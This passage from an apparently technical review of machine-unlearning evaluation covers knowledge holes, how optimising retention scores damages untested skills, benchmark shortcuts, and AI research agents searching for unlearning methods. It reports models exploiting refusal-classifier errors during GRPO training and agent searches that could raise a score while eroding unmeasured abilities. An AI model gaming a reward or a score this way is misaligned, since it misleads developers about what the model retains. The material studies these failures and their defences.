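| LLMU, no repair | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuned, prediction loss | 10% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned, KL | 90% | 0% | 15.0% |
| New retain set, round 1 | 0% | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| New retain set, round 2 | 0% | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| New retain set, round 3 | 0% | 27.6% | 91.7% |

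Fine-tuning restored performance on the adjacent prompts but also brought back harmful answers. The KL version did best on new prompts and worst on harm, probably because it had largely undone the unlearning. The fine-tuning used no forget data, so nothing in it suppressed the harmful answers. The scores on adjacent prompts also overstate the repair, because the model had trained on those same prompts.

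Adding the prompts to the retain set kept harmful answers at zero, but only weakly protected even the prompts that were added. Of the 600 searched prompts in the first new retain set, 538 had a grade below 2 before the repair and 373 still did afterwards. In round 2, the adjacent prompts did worse than with no repair, but this may be chance, since each round had only one run and results differed widely between seeds.

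The results don't establish Ko and colleagues' conclusion that fixing old failures creates new ones, because each new search again kept only the prompts on which the model failed. The first search could easily have missed a failure that the second one found. Ko and colleagues could have checked this by testing the first unlearned model on the newly found prompts. If it failed on them too, the failures were old. The number of failures per thousand prompts tried would also show whether failures were becoming rarer, which the share at the lowest grade can't show.

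They recommend predicting which knowledge is at risk and protecting it in advance. Su and colleagues' predictor and Xu and colleagues' sampling rule are attempts at this, and both rely on distance from the forget set.

### Models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) looks for knowledge holes in models that take pictures as well as text. The forget set was 6,128 unsafe questions about images, with harmful answers, and the retain set was the same number of ordinary science questions.

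The test by You and colleagues is a fixed set of 800 prompts and doesn't use a search. GPT-4o extracted the form of a harmful answer, such as its numbered steps or a phrase like "fill A with B", and wrote a harmless task in the same form. One prompt describes mixing baking soda with citric acid and packing the powder tightly into a round mould, then asks for the remaining steps. The tasks came from 150 combinations of everyday subjects and task types, and the researchers inspected every prompt by hand. Each model answered every prompt three times, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

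In the table, "harm" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, MM-Vet is a general test of how well a model understands images, and "quality" is the average grade on the 800 prompts.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B: harm | MM-Vet | Quality | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: harm | MM-Vet | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.00 | 23.80 | 7.17 | 17.00 | 47.25 | 7.19 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 60.30 | 24.19 | 2.85 | 24.83 | 53.14 | 7.13 |
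| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| Refusal training | 5.43 | 23.39 | 3.96 | 5.61 | 56.85 | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 25.32 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 44.26 | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 0.00 | 25.38 | 7.07 | 80.33 | 54.00 | 7.16 |

RMU again gives the clearest evidence of hidden damage. It removed the harmful answers from both models and left their MM-Vet scores within three points of the originals, but the models then wrote almost nothing usable on the 800 harmless prompts. Refusal training did less damage to LLaVA, which refused about a third of these prompts. You et al. conclude that holes are a systematic result of unlearning, but two results don't fit. NPO damaged both models so severely that any benchmark would show it, and gradient ascent with a KL term left no hole in Qwen but also failed to reduce harm there.

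The fixed tests showed some damage here too. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA fell from 39.56 to 31.69 after RMU and to 29.13 after refusal training. Some of the benchmark numbers need checking, because two methods have the same Qwen scores as each other on both VizWiz and another test, which may be a copying error.

You et al. chose these prompts before seeing any failures, so the average grades estimate how often the models fail on prompts of this kind. But few ordinary requests copy the layout of a bomb recipe. The study tested mainly patterns in text and did not establish whether forgetting pictures of weapons makes a model worse at recognising tools.

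The paper's proposed repair, SPAR, finds the directions in which a reference model's activations vary most and removes them before computing the forget loss. These directions are assumed to carry general sentence structure, so the loss should then act mainly on content. Another loss term trains the model to predict the structural words of the harmful answers, with the content words masked and the picture blank.

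The repair worked very well on LLaVA. But the training uses sentence patterns from the forget set, and the 800 test prompts reuse patterns from the same answers, so the test is not independent of the repair. The LLaVA result also depends on the weight of the retain term. At a third of the chosen weight, quality fell to 3.24, and at three times the chosen weight, harm rose to 66.67 per cent.

SPAR raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 17 to 80 per cent. You et al. suggest that Qwen's smaller activation vectors mix structure with content, and that SPAR may have treated Qwen's tendency to refuse as structure. With the filtering turned off, Qwen answered 18.67 per cent of harmful requests, about the same as the original model.

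### Running a search with a random sample beside it

To copy Ko and colleagues' search, an evaluator needs a generator, a set of seed questions and a grader. Hong and colleagues have published code for the generator, and the main change needed is to replace their toxicity classifier with a grader of answer quality. The evaluator should then retest every prompt found on both the original and unlearned models, and keep those that the original answers well and the unlearned model still answers badly. The evaluator should also publish the number of prompts at each stage, from all the questions tried to the final set.

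The evaluator should also run the search against the original model, with the same seeds and budget. If it finds as many bad answers there, the results mostly reflect how good the search is at finding bad answers. Ko and colleagues report no such control. Their original models did well on the prompts the search found, so unlearning very likely caused the gibberish. But the search selected prompts only for the unlearned model's failures. With milder failures, such as wrong dates, the same selection could make one of two equally good models look worse.

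The search itself takes a moderate amount of computation. If the paper means 128 questions per epoch, one run takes 6,400 answers and as many grades. Ko and colleagues ran all their experiments on an H100, a data-centre processor, but don't give the running time. The filter can take more computation than the search. Comparing 1,627 prompts with 200 forget texts, each pair separately, would take about 325,000 calls to the grader. Comparing each prompt only with its five most similar texts would take about 8,000.

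Song and colleagues' method does not require training a generator. It starts with 40 random Wikipedia paragraphs, generates 25 questions about each, and then moves to paragraphs similar to those where the model got more than half the questions wrong. In one comparison, they budgeted 20,000 calls to the tested model, not counting the work of writing the questions. Their questions were multiple-choice, but an evaluator of unlearning should use questions that require written answers.

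Neither search estimates how common holes are. To estimate this, the evaluator draws random prompts from a stated population, such as a month of user questions, before looking at any results. Both models answer each prompt, and the grader doesn't know which model wrote which answer. A prompt counts as a hole if it meets the four conditions, with "well" and "badly" defined by fixed grades. A sample of 1,000 prompts requires 2,000 answers, less than a third of the number one search requires. If the sample contains no holes, the true share is probably below 0.3 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). To see how many apparent holes are only noise, the evaluator can have the original model answer every prompt twice and count the apparent holes between its two answers.

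Questions near the forgotten subject may be too rare in such a sample to measure, so it helps to sample them separately and weight the results:

$$\hat p = \sum_h w_h\, \hat p_h, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\, \hat p_h (1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here w_h is group h's share of real use, p̂_h is the share of its sampled prompts that are holes, and n_h is the number of prompts sampled. Suppose that 1 per cent of users' questions are close to the forgotten subject, and that 48 of 105 sampled from these are holes, as with RMU's adjacent prompts, compared with 5 of 1,000 sampled from the rest. The estimated share of holes among all questions is then 0.95 per cent, with a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. Nearly half of the holes that users meet come from the 1 per cent of questions close to the forgotten subject.

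The search can help the evaluator choose which groups of questions to test. For example, if it finds that the model writes nonsense about edible mushrooms, the evaluator can draw 200 new questions on food safety, without consulting the model, and measure how many the model fails.

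## How optimisation can satisfy the retention score and damage other skills

The searches for knowledge holes found models that wrote nonsense about mushrooms and dental care although their MMLU scores had hardly changed. Nobody had trained the models to fail on these topics, but the training lowered one number and held another roughly steady, and neither number depended on the models' answers about them. A model with three weights can show how this happens.

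### A model with three weights

Suppose a model's output on a question x is f(x) = w · x, where the three entries of x show how much the question uses each of three skills, and w holds the model's weights. If training changes the weights by δ, the output changes by δ · x. Unlearning must lower the output on the forget question, (1,1,1), by 3. This question uses all three skills equally. The questions (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) use one skill each, and any fall in the output on one of them counts as a loss of that skill.

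Many weight changes would achieve this. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from the original weights, converges to the smallest of them, −(1,1,1). This change lowers the score on each single-skill question by 1.

Suppose the developer adds (1,0,0) to the training loss as a retain question and holds its output fixed. The first weight can no longer change, so the smallest change becomes −1.5(0,1,1). The retention score is perfect, but the output on (0,1,0), which nobody measures, now falls by 1.5 instead of 1. If the developer retains (1,1,0) instead, the smallest change is −3(0,0,1), which leaves the output on (0,1,0) unchanged but lowers the output on (0,0,1) by the full 3.

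| Question held fixed | Weight change | Loss on (1,0,0) | Loss on (0,1,0) | Loss on (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −(1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | −1.5(0,1,1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1,1,0) | −3(0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For any number of skills, let P be the projection onto the space that the retain questions span. The part of the forget question x_f that they do not cover is u, and c is the required fall in output:

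$$u = (I-P)\,x_f, \qquad \delta = -\frac{c\,u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{loss on } q = \frac{c\,\langle q, u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The loss on every retain question is zero because u is at right angles to all of them. As the retain questions cover more of x_f, u gets shorter, and the weights have to change more in directions those questions don't test to produce the same fall.

In this example the losses in each row of the table add up to 3, because the forget question is the sum of the three single-skill questions. Retention can shift loss from one question to another but can't reduce the total. Holding all three questions fixed would make forgetting impossible.

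A perfect score on some retain questions protects nothing. The question (1,−1,0), for example, is at right angles to the forget question, so its output stays the same whether or not the developer trains on it. A retain question that combines two skills can also hide damage to both. If the forget question is (2,1,1) and the developer holds the output of (1,1,0) fixed, the smallest change is (−1,1,−2). The first skill falls by 1 and the second rises by 1, so the output of the retain question doesn't change.

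### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, but for a small change in its weights θ it behaves almost like one:

$$f(x;\theta+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient replaces x, so two questions overlap if their outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. This would explain why the studies of adjacent knowledge found the largest losses close to the target.

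Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove three results of this kind, each of which compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference. The simplest concerns gradient ascent on one deleted example x_f in linear regression. For a retained example x_q, the expected squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\, C\,\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the data grow. Here σ² is the noise in the data, and C is the same for every retained example. Doubling the overlap with the deleted example therefore quadruples the damage.

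Their other two results concern random labelling, which trains the model on coin-flip labels for the forget examples. In logistic regression, the effect of these labels on a retained example depends on how much of that example lies in the space spanned by the forget examples. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, training on the whole retain set at the same time removes the error on every retained training example, but not on new examples nearby.

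The three-weight model shows how unlearning can preserve the prediction on a retained example but change predictions elsewhere. Coin-flip labels average to a probability of one half, so the model learns log-odds of zero on the forget example, whatever a retrained model would predict there. If the retained example is (1,0,0) with log-odds of 2, and the forget example is again (1,1,1), the retrained model has weights (2,0,0) and the unlearned model has (2,−1,−1). The two models agree exactly on the retained example, but halfway between the two examples, at (1, 0.5, 0.5), the retrained model's log-odds are still 2, a probability of 88 per cent, while the unlearned model's are 1, or 73 per cent.

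To see the effect in a real network, Dolgova and Stich trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and then removed half of the training pictures of couches. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model | All kept pictures | All test pictures | Kept couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.9 | 72.1 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
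| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 70.8 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates the effect of each training example on the weights, scored within 0.6 points of the reference on both overall measures but 25 points below it on the couch pictures it was supposed to keep. After gradient ascent, the model was about as accurate on the deleted couch pictures as on the kept ones, so the method made the model worse on couches in general and hardly singled out the deleted pictures.

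Dolgova and Stich's remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small second network on the kept pictures that most resemble the deleted ones, then uses its predictions on the deleted pictures as training targets in place of random labels. This network has never seen the deleted couches, so its guesses should be roughly those of a retrained model. The choice of kept pictures matters. When they trained the second network on random ones, the unlearned model's accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0 per cent, far below the reference's 47.4. The remedy took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent, and still left accuracy on test couches 6.6 points below the reference.

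The fixed total of 3 does not carry over to a large network, which has far more weights than the toy model. There, a forget question may depend on a direction that no other question uses. If the forget question in the toy model gains a fourth entry, becoming (1,1,1,1), and all three skills are held fixed, the model can take the whole 3 from the fourth weight and lose nothing else. Collateral damage is therefore not inevitable, but the loss does not penalise damage to skills it leaves out. In real training, the retain term is also a penalty rather than a strict constraint, so it allows some loss on retain questions, and the gradients change as the weights move.

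Dolgova and Stich tested only image classifiers, and their proofs do not cover NPO or RMU. They also did not test the toy model's more specific prediction that protecting some skills increases the damage to others. One earlier result is consistent with that prediction. When Peleg and colleagues trained Ministral-3-3B with retain questions from the nearer tiers, the model lost more on the distant tiers that were absent from training.

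### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Developers optimise by selecting models as well as by training them. They try several learning rates, retain weights and stopping points, and keep the model with the best scores. This selection uses no gradients, but like training it favours models whose damage falls outside the tests, because that damage does not lower the scores.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, documented such a search in detail. Their question was whether text written by a language model could replace an expert's forget set. They applied RMU, ELM and representation rerouting to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, tried a grid of settings for each combination, and ranked the results by

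$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

S_f is the percentage change in WMDP accuracy. S_r is the average percentage change on GSM8K, TriviaQA and tinyMMLU, a sample of about 100 MMLU questions. They then ran the three best settings on the full MMLU and published the averages, with separate scores for the subjects closest to the target. These are two of the results for removing cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral with representation rerouting.

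| Forget text | U | S_r with full MMLU | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 41.5% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Synthetic textbook | 20.3 | −1.9 | 23.9% | 57.4% | 33.7% |
| Synthetic list of facts | 18.7 | −2.6 | 24.9% | 58.7% | 51.7% |

The textbook is the better forget text as measured by U, but it halved the model's computer security score, leaving it 18 points lower than the list of facts did. Most of the textbook's lead comes from lowering WMDP accuracy by one more point, which adds 1.2 units to U. That point is not evidence of more forgetting, because both models were below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If U gave no credit for falling below that level, the textbook would lead by only 0.4.

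Selection on U does not always go wrong. The highest value for removing biosecurity knowledge from Mistral belonged to representation rerouting with the expert's forget text, and that model lost only three points in college biology and one in college medicine. (The study's RMU results need checking. Mistral's MMLU score stayed between 59.6 and 59.8 per cent after all five cybersecurity runs, even the one that cut GSM8K from 50.2 to 4.5, and the biosecurity results seem to have the two models' RMU scores on MMLU interchanged.)

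Rescoring on the full MMLU helps guard against choosing a setting that scored well by luck. Suppose that 20 settings do equal damage, and that a tenth of the answers on a 100-question test flip at random from one setting to the next. The standard error is then about 3.2 points, and the best of the 20 will on average look about six points better than it is. Rescoring on a fresh and much larger set of questions removes this bias. It doesn't help detect damage to a skill that both tests barely cover. For example, the full MMLU average fell by only 2.2 points for the model that lost half of its computer security score.

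### Choosing the forget data

Someone also has to decide which text the model should unlearn from. A songwriter might ask a company to stop its model from reciting a song, but fragments of the lyrics appear in reviews, forum posts and computer code. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for studying this choice that contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts.

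The test slides a window along each text. A window counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters. Each unlearning request covers 50 works. After unlearning, windows from those works should no longer be extractable, and windows from all other works should be as extractable as before.

Three of the methods for choosing forget text search a large training corpus for passages that match the requested works. A fourth, the evaluation-aware curator, takes every window the test will use to score the model. Jha and colleagues include it to test the evaluation, not as a practical method. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the search methods removed on average 20 to 22 per cent of the requested extractable windows and 23 to 26 per cent of the other extractable windows. The evaluation-aware curator removed 99.4 per cent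 of the requested windows and 86.3 per cent of the others.

The table shows the damage to other abilities with the evaluation-aware curator and SimNPO. The last four columns give changes in percentage points. BBH is a set of hard reasoning problems, HumanEval+ tests programming, and the last column covers factual questions about the songs and books.

| Model | Other works' windows removed | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval+ | Facts about the works |
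|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | −11.8 | −37.6 | +3.7 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.4% | +3.6 | −29.4 | +1.2 | −6.1 |
| Nemotron-9B | 80.3% | −23.1 | −22.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | −3.0 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −21.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72.2% | +2.8 | −0.1 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 97.0% | +3.2 | −3.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |

No single test would have been an adequate measure of retention for all six models. A team that tested Llama only on programming would have reported an improvement. Gemma's GSM8K score rose, but its reasoning score fell by 29 points. Qwen's reasoning is almost intact, but it can no longer answer a fifth of the questions about the works themselves, which the unlearning request did not cover.

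Jha and colleagues then gave the same forget text to UNDIAL, the method that imitates the model's own earlier predictions. On the three models they tested, the average of six general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points and every requested window disappeared, a complete success by the usual pair of scores. But 84 per cent of the extractable windows from other works also disappeared, so the method had mostly suppressed recitation in general. Whether that counts as harm depends on the developer, who may be glad to lose other copyrighted lyrics but want to keep a poem in the public domain. Either way, the method removed more than the request specified, and the general benchmarks could not have detected this.

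The result depends on the unlearning method as well as the forget text. Using the same set of search results, SimNPO removed an average of 10.5 per cent of the requested windows across three models, while UNDIAL removed 98.2 per cent. The curators also returned different amounts of text, which changed the number of training steps, so differences between curators may reflect the quantity of text as well as the choice of text.

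### Choosing the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn behaviour that the reward favours but the developer did not intend. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* shows how much outcomes can differ across four reward rules.

The study uses an algorithm called GRPO. For each question about a forgotten celebrity, the model writes eight answers with rewards r₁ to r₈. The advantage of answer i is

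$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen behavior that the model already shows sometimes.

The lexical rule gives a reward F of 1 if the answer contains none of a list of forbidden terms, and 0 otherwise. A refusal or an irrelevant answer therefore gets the full reward if it avoids those terms. The anti-refusal rule is meant to lower the reward for refusals by using 0.4F + 0.6NF, where N is a classifier's estimate that the answer isn't a refusal. The rubric rule has a language model read the answer and gives full reward only for useful information on a broader topic that reveals nothing about the celebrity. For contrast, the refusal rule rewards refusals.

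A different language model then graded answers to questions not used in training. The table shows medians over ten celebrities for the 3-billion-parameter model after a short supervised warm-up. An answer can belong to more than one category.

| Reward rule | Change in RWKU neighbour score | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals the celebrity's details | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
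| Lexical | −0.073 | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-refusal | −0.057 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | −0.100 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | −0.129 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

RWKU's forget score barely reflects these differences, since it fell by 0.316 under the lexical rule and 0.261 under the refusal rule. The lexical rule did worse on smaller models, where at least 98 per cent of answers were refusals or avoided the topic.

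Some models exploited errors in the refusal classifier. One model, trained with the anti-refusal rule, was asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Karl Marx. It apologised, cited an edict on internet security and offered help with something else, but the classifier did not count this as a refusal. Another model, trained with the refusal rule, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier counted as a refusal.

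The rubric rule performs best, but the warm-up had already trained every model on the kind of answer this rule rewards, and without a warm-up the larger models rarely learned anything from it. The rule can also give full reward to a poor answer, such as one that replied to a question about Bruce Lee's martial art with generic and partly doubtful remarks on taekwondo and karate films.

General benchmarks are unlikely to be enough to choose between reward rules. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) compared several other rules on RWKU with 20 targets. Under every rule, the scores for general ability, reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency changed by at most 0.014, while a score for neighbouring knowledge fell.

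### Choosing the method

Researchers also choose between whole methods, and the benchmark influences which ones look promising. The name filter that Thaker and colleagues tried on TOFU is an extreme case. In the largest task, it missed only one question-answer pair, because the pair gave the author's surname without the first name. The filter can't lower the score on TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, because they never mention the invented names.

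In the toy model, the author's full name corresponds to the fourth entry, a feature of every forget question and no retain question. Unlearning that acts on this feature doesn't lower the retention score, but the model may still answer a question that describes the author without naming anyone.

Thaker and colleagues built the filter to expose the weakness. The shortcut in ECO, which classifies prompts and distorts those it recognises as forget prompts, seems to have been accidental. For WMDP, ECO's developers trained the classifier on test questions instead of the forget text that the benchmark supplies. The evaluation program puts a line naming the topic before every question. The retain questions generally came from MMLU subjects such as "college biology", while the hazardous questions had topics that did not include the word "college". The classifier learned to separate the two groups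 perfectly by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent, which is worse than chance.

The shortcut inflated both the retain and forget scores. The model did not refuse or garble any answers in the retain set, and it answered no questions in the forget set, because of a word that real users have no reason to type. A classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained on a separate set of WMDP questions still worked reasonably well, so the idea behind ECO may be sound despite the flawed evidence published for it.

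### SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition with a floor

Competitions put many teams to work on one score, and the organisers of an unlearning competition in 2025 expected some entries to ruin the model. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe the rules. Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on forget and retain documents that the teams had never seen. The final score was the plain average of three numbers:

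- **Task aggregate**, the harmonic mean of 12 scores for reciting documents and answering questions about them, on both the forget and the retain set.
- **Membership score**, 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|, where AUC measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten documents from documents the model never saw. It is 1 when the attacker can only guess.
- **MMLU accuracy.**

For the 7-billion-parameter model, an entry also needed an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, 75 per cent of the accuracy of the original model. The organisers added this minimum to exclude trivial solutions such as gradient ascent.

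They needed it because a model could lose everything MMLU measures and still score well. The original model's MMLU accuracy must have been about 0.495, and guessing earns 0.25. A team whose model was reduced to guessing would therefore lose only 0.245 ÷ 3, or about 0.08, from its final score, while the membership score alone could add 0.33. *LUME*, the paper on the competition's dataset by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, reports that gradient ascent drove the scores on forget and retain documents to zero and the attacker's AUC to about 0.5. Such a model would have a task aggregate of 0, a membership score near 1 and an MMLU accuracy near 0.25, for a final score of about 0.42, which is higher than the fourth-placed team's.

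| Entry, 7B model | Final score | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.711 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 |
| AILS-NTUA (first) | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| ZJUKLAB (second) | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| YNU (third) | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |

Without the minimum MMLU score, SHA256 would have won with a model barely better than guessing on that benchmark. The team doesn't seem to have intended this. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) attributes the result to overfitting on the organisers' private data, which was about twice the size of the public set, and concludes that larger models need fewer update steps.

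The floor of 0.371 allowed a model to lose half of the original's margin over guessing. There was no floor for the 1-billion-parameter model, which had started close to chance. The top five entries for that model all scored between 0.242 and 0.250, so a third of their final score was nearly the same.

ZJUKLAB's entry kept 95 per cent of the original MMLU accuracy, well above the floor. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested the model on 50 common-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, written in the same form as the forget questions. Its score on them fell from 0.88 to 0.35 after unlearning. Asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the model wrote a string of sixes. It gave the same reply when asked for a forgotten person's email address, but it gave a full date of birth for an invented person in the retain set.

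This is the three-weight model in practice. The training loss included two retain terms, and the final score included both the retain documents and MMLU, but the damage appeared in written answers to ordinary questions that neither of them covered. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that training lowered the loss through a shortcut, since one of the three tasks was full of phone numbers and other digits.

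### Gaming, ordinary selection and the defences

None of these studies documents deliberate gaming, in which someone raises the score with a method they know defeats the purpose of the test. Researchers built the name filter and the evaluation-aware curator to show what could pass the benchmarks. SHA256 overfitted, and ECO's developers probably never noticed the word "college". The models trained with GRPO had no plan, since the algorithm only reinforced answers that happened to earn a reward.

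If a retention test misses a skill, keeping the best-scoring candidate can damage that skill even when nobody is trying to game the test. The harm to users and the published score are the same as with deliberate gaming. A rule against cheating would therefore have prevented almost none of the failures in this section. More candidates make the problem worse, which matters when an AI agent can write and score hundreds of them.

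Researchers have tried several defences, and each covers a different gap:

- **A minimum retention score** stops collapse. In SemEval it excluded SHA256's ruined model and passed ZJUKLAB's. Rescaling MMLU so that guessing counts as 0 and the original model as 1 would have helped as well, because AILS-NTUA would then have beaten SHA256 by 0.82 to 0.65 even without a floor.
- **Private forget and retain data** prevent a team from fitting its method to the exact test documents. They exposed SHA256's overfitting, but they do not protect skills outside the test.
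- **A separate judge** kept the GRPO study from grading models with the rule that had trained them, and it caught the evasive answer about Marx. Both the rubric's judge and the final judge were GPT models, however, so they may share some blind spots.
- **A change of format** revealed ECO's shortcut as soon as Thaker and colleagues removed one line from the prompt. They recommend that benchmarks hold back questions in formats that developers haven't seen.
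- **Better training targets** act on the damage itself. Local Teacher Distillation is the best-tested example here, though only on images and with forget sets that resemble each other closely.

Adding newly discovered failures to the retain set is less effective than it sounds, because the searches described earlier still found bad answers after each addition.

A held-out test also stops being independent once a developer changes a setting in response to its result, because the test is then part of the selection, as the MUSE stopping rule showed. If the final model fails on fresh questions, the next version has to be tested on a new set. Publishing the number of candidates compared and the scores used to choose among them also helps, because a retention score from a single run is stronger evidence than the same score from the best of 200 runs.

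## When an AI research agent optimises the unlearning score

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes a change to some code, runs the experiment, reads the score and decides what to try next. It needs a task with a score to improve and experiments short enough to repeat many times. Unlearning offers both, because benchmarks such as TOFU come with public code, a baseline method and a scoring script, and an attempt on a small model takes less than an hour on one processor. An agent can try hundreds of methods before anyone looks at one of the resulting models, whereas a human team might compare twenty settings.

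### What a longer search does to an untested skill

Suppose that each candidate method has a score S, which the agent sees, and causes a loss U on skills that nobody tests. Both vary across candidates in a roughly normal distribution, with correlation ρ. If the agent keeps the best of N candidates, the expected untested loss exceeds that of a randomly chosen candidate by

$$\Delta U = \rho\,\sigma_U\,m_N$$

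Here σ_U is the standard deviation of U, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. m_N is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If σ_U is 5 points and ρ is 0.3, the extra loss is 2.3 points after 10 attempts, 3.8 after 100 and 4.9 after 1,000.

The result depends heavily on ρ. If ρ is zero, a search of any length does no harm to the untested skills on average, and if it is negative, the search protects them. A positive value is plausible for unlearning, because methods that remove more of the target knowledge have often also damaged neighbouring knowledge. Adding a test of the neighbouring knowledge to S should lower ρ.

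The formula assumes a fixed pool of candidates, but agents also build new attempts on their best earlier ones. This shifts the pool towards whatever raises S, so the untested loss could grow faster than the formula predicts.

### FML-bench: a forgetting score and a request to preserve utility

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, one of which is unlearning. Each agent had 100 steps per task and repeated each task three times. A step is one run of the validation experiment. All six agents used the language model GPT-5.4 and differed only in how they searched.

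The unlearning task starts from gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B and asks for a better method. The score s is −log₁₀ of TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference on the forget set, so 0 would be perfect. Gradient ascent scores 166.80, a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The published result is the share of that distance that the agent removed:

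$$\hat p = \max\left(0,\ \frac{166.80 - s}{166.80}\right)$$

The p-values in the table follow from this formula.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean of three runs | Equivalent p-value | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v1 | Tests a batch of separate ideas | 0.968 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.971 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Extends the best branch of a tree | 0.944 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.962 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.921 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.973 |
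| Autoresearch | Keeps only changes that improve the score | 0.896 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.973 |
| AIDE | Improves the best attempt, repairs broken ones | 0.831 | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.993 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.794 | 10⁻³⁴ | 0.839 |

In 17 of the 18 runs, the test still easily distinguished the unlearned model from the reference, although these results look near-perfect. The exception is AIDE's best run, with a p-value of about 0.07. AIDE's other two runs had an average score of 0.75.

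The baseline, gradient ascent, is also very weak. It ruins the model, and a ruined model scores badly on this test, so an agent can do much better just by causing less damage. Zou and colleagues don't report the model's score before unlearning. If its p-value were 10⁻²⁰, an agent that left the model unchanged would get 0.88, more than AIDE or OpenEvolve averaged. Anyone who reuses the task should publish the score before unlearning.

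The agent is instructed to improve the score "while preserving model utility on the retain set", but the score uses only the forget set. FML-bench's software can flag results that break a task's constraints, and its privacy task requires accuracy to stay within 1 per cent of the baseline. For unlearning, Zou and colleagues state no threshold and publish no utility figure, so it is unclear from the paper whether anything enforced the instruction to preserve utility.

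If nothing checked retention, it depended on how closely the language model followed one clause of its prompt. Autoresearch keeps a change only if the validation score strictly improves. It would therefore discard a change that restored knowledge of the retained authors but left the forget score the same, and keep one that slightly improved the forget score but erased knowledge of some of those authors. The agents may still have written methods with a sensible retain term, since the prompt suggested one. Running TOFU's model utility metric on the 18 final models would show how much they retained.

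The benchmark protects its scoring code by letting agents edit only listed files and checking after each run that the protected files are unchanged. This prevents tampering with the score, but it doesn't address skills that the score doesn't measure.

### MLRC-Bench: retention as a factor in the score

A score can include retention directly. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report on an unlearning competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, which drew nearly 1,200 teams. The model was an image classifier that sorts photographs of faces into ten age groups. The competition's score is

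$$\text{Score} = F \times \frac{RA_u}{RA_r} \times \frac{TA_u}{TA_r}$$

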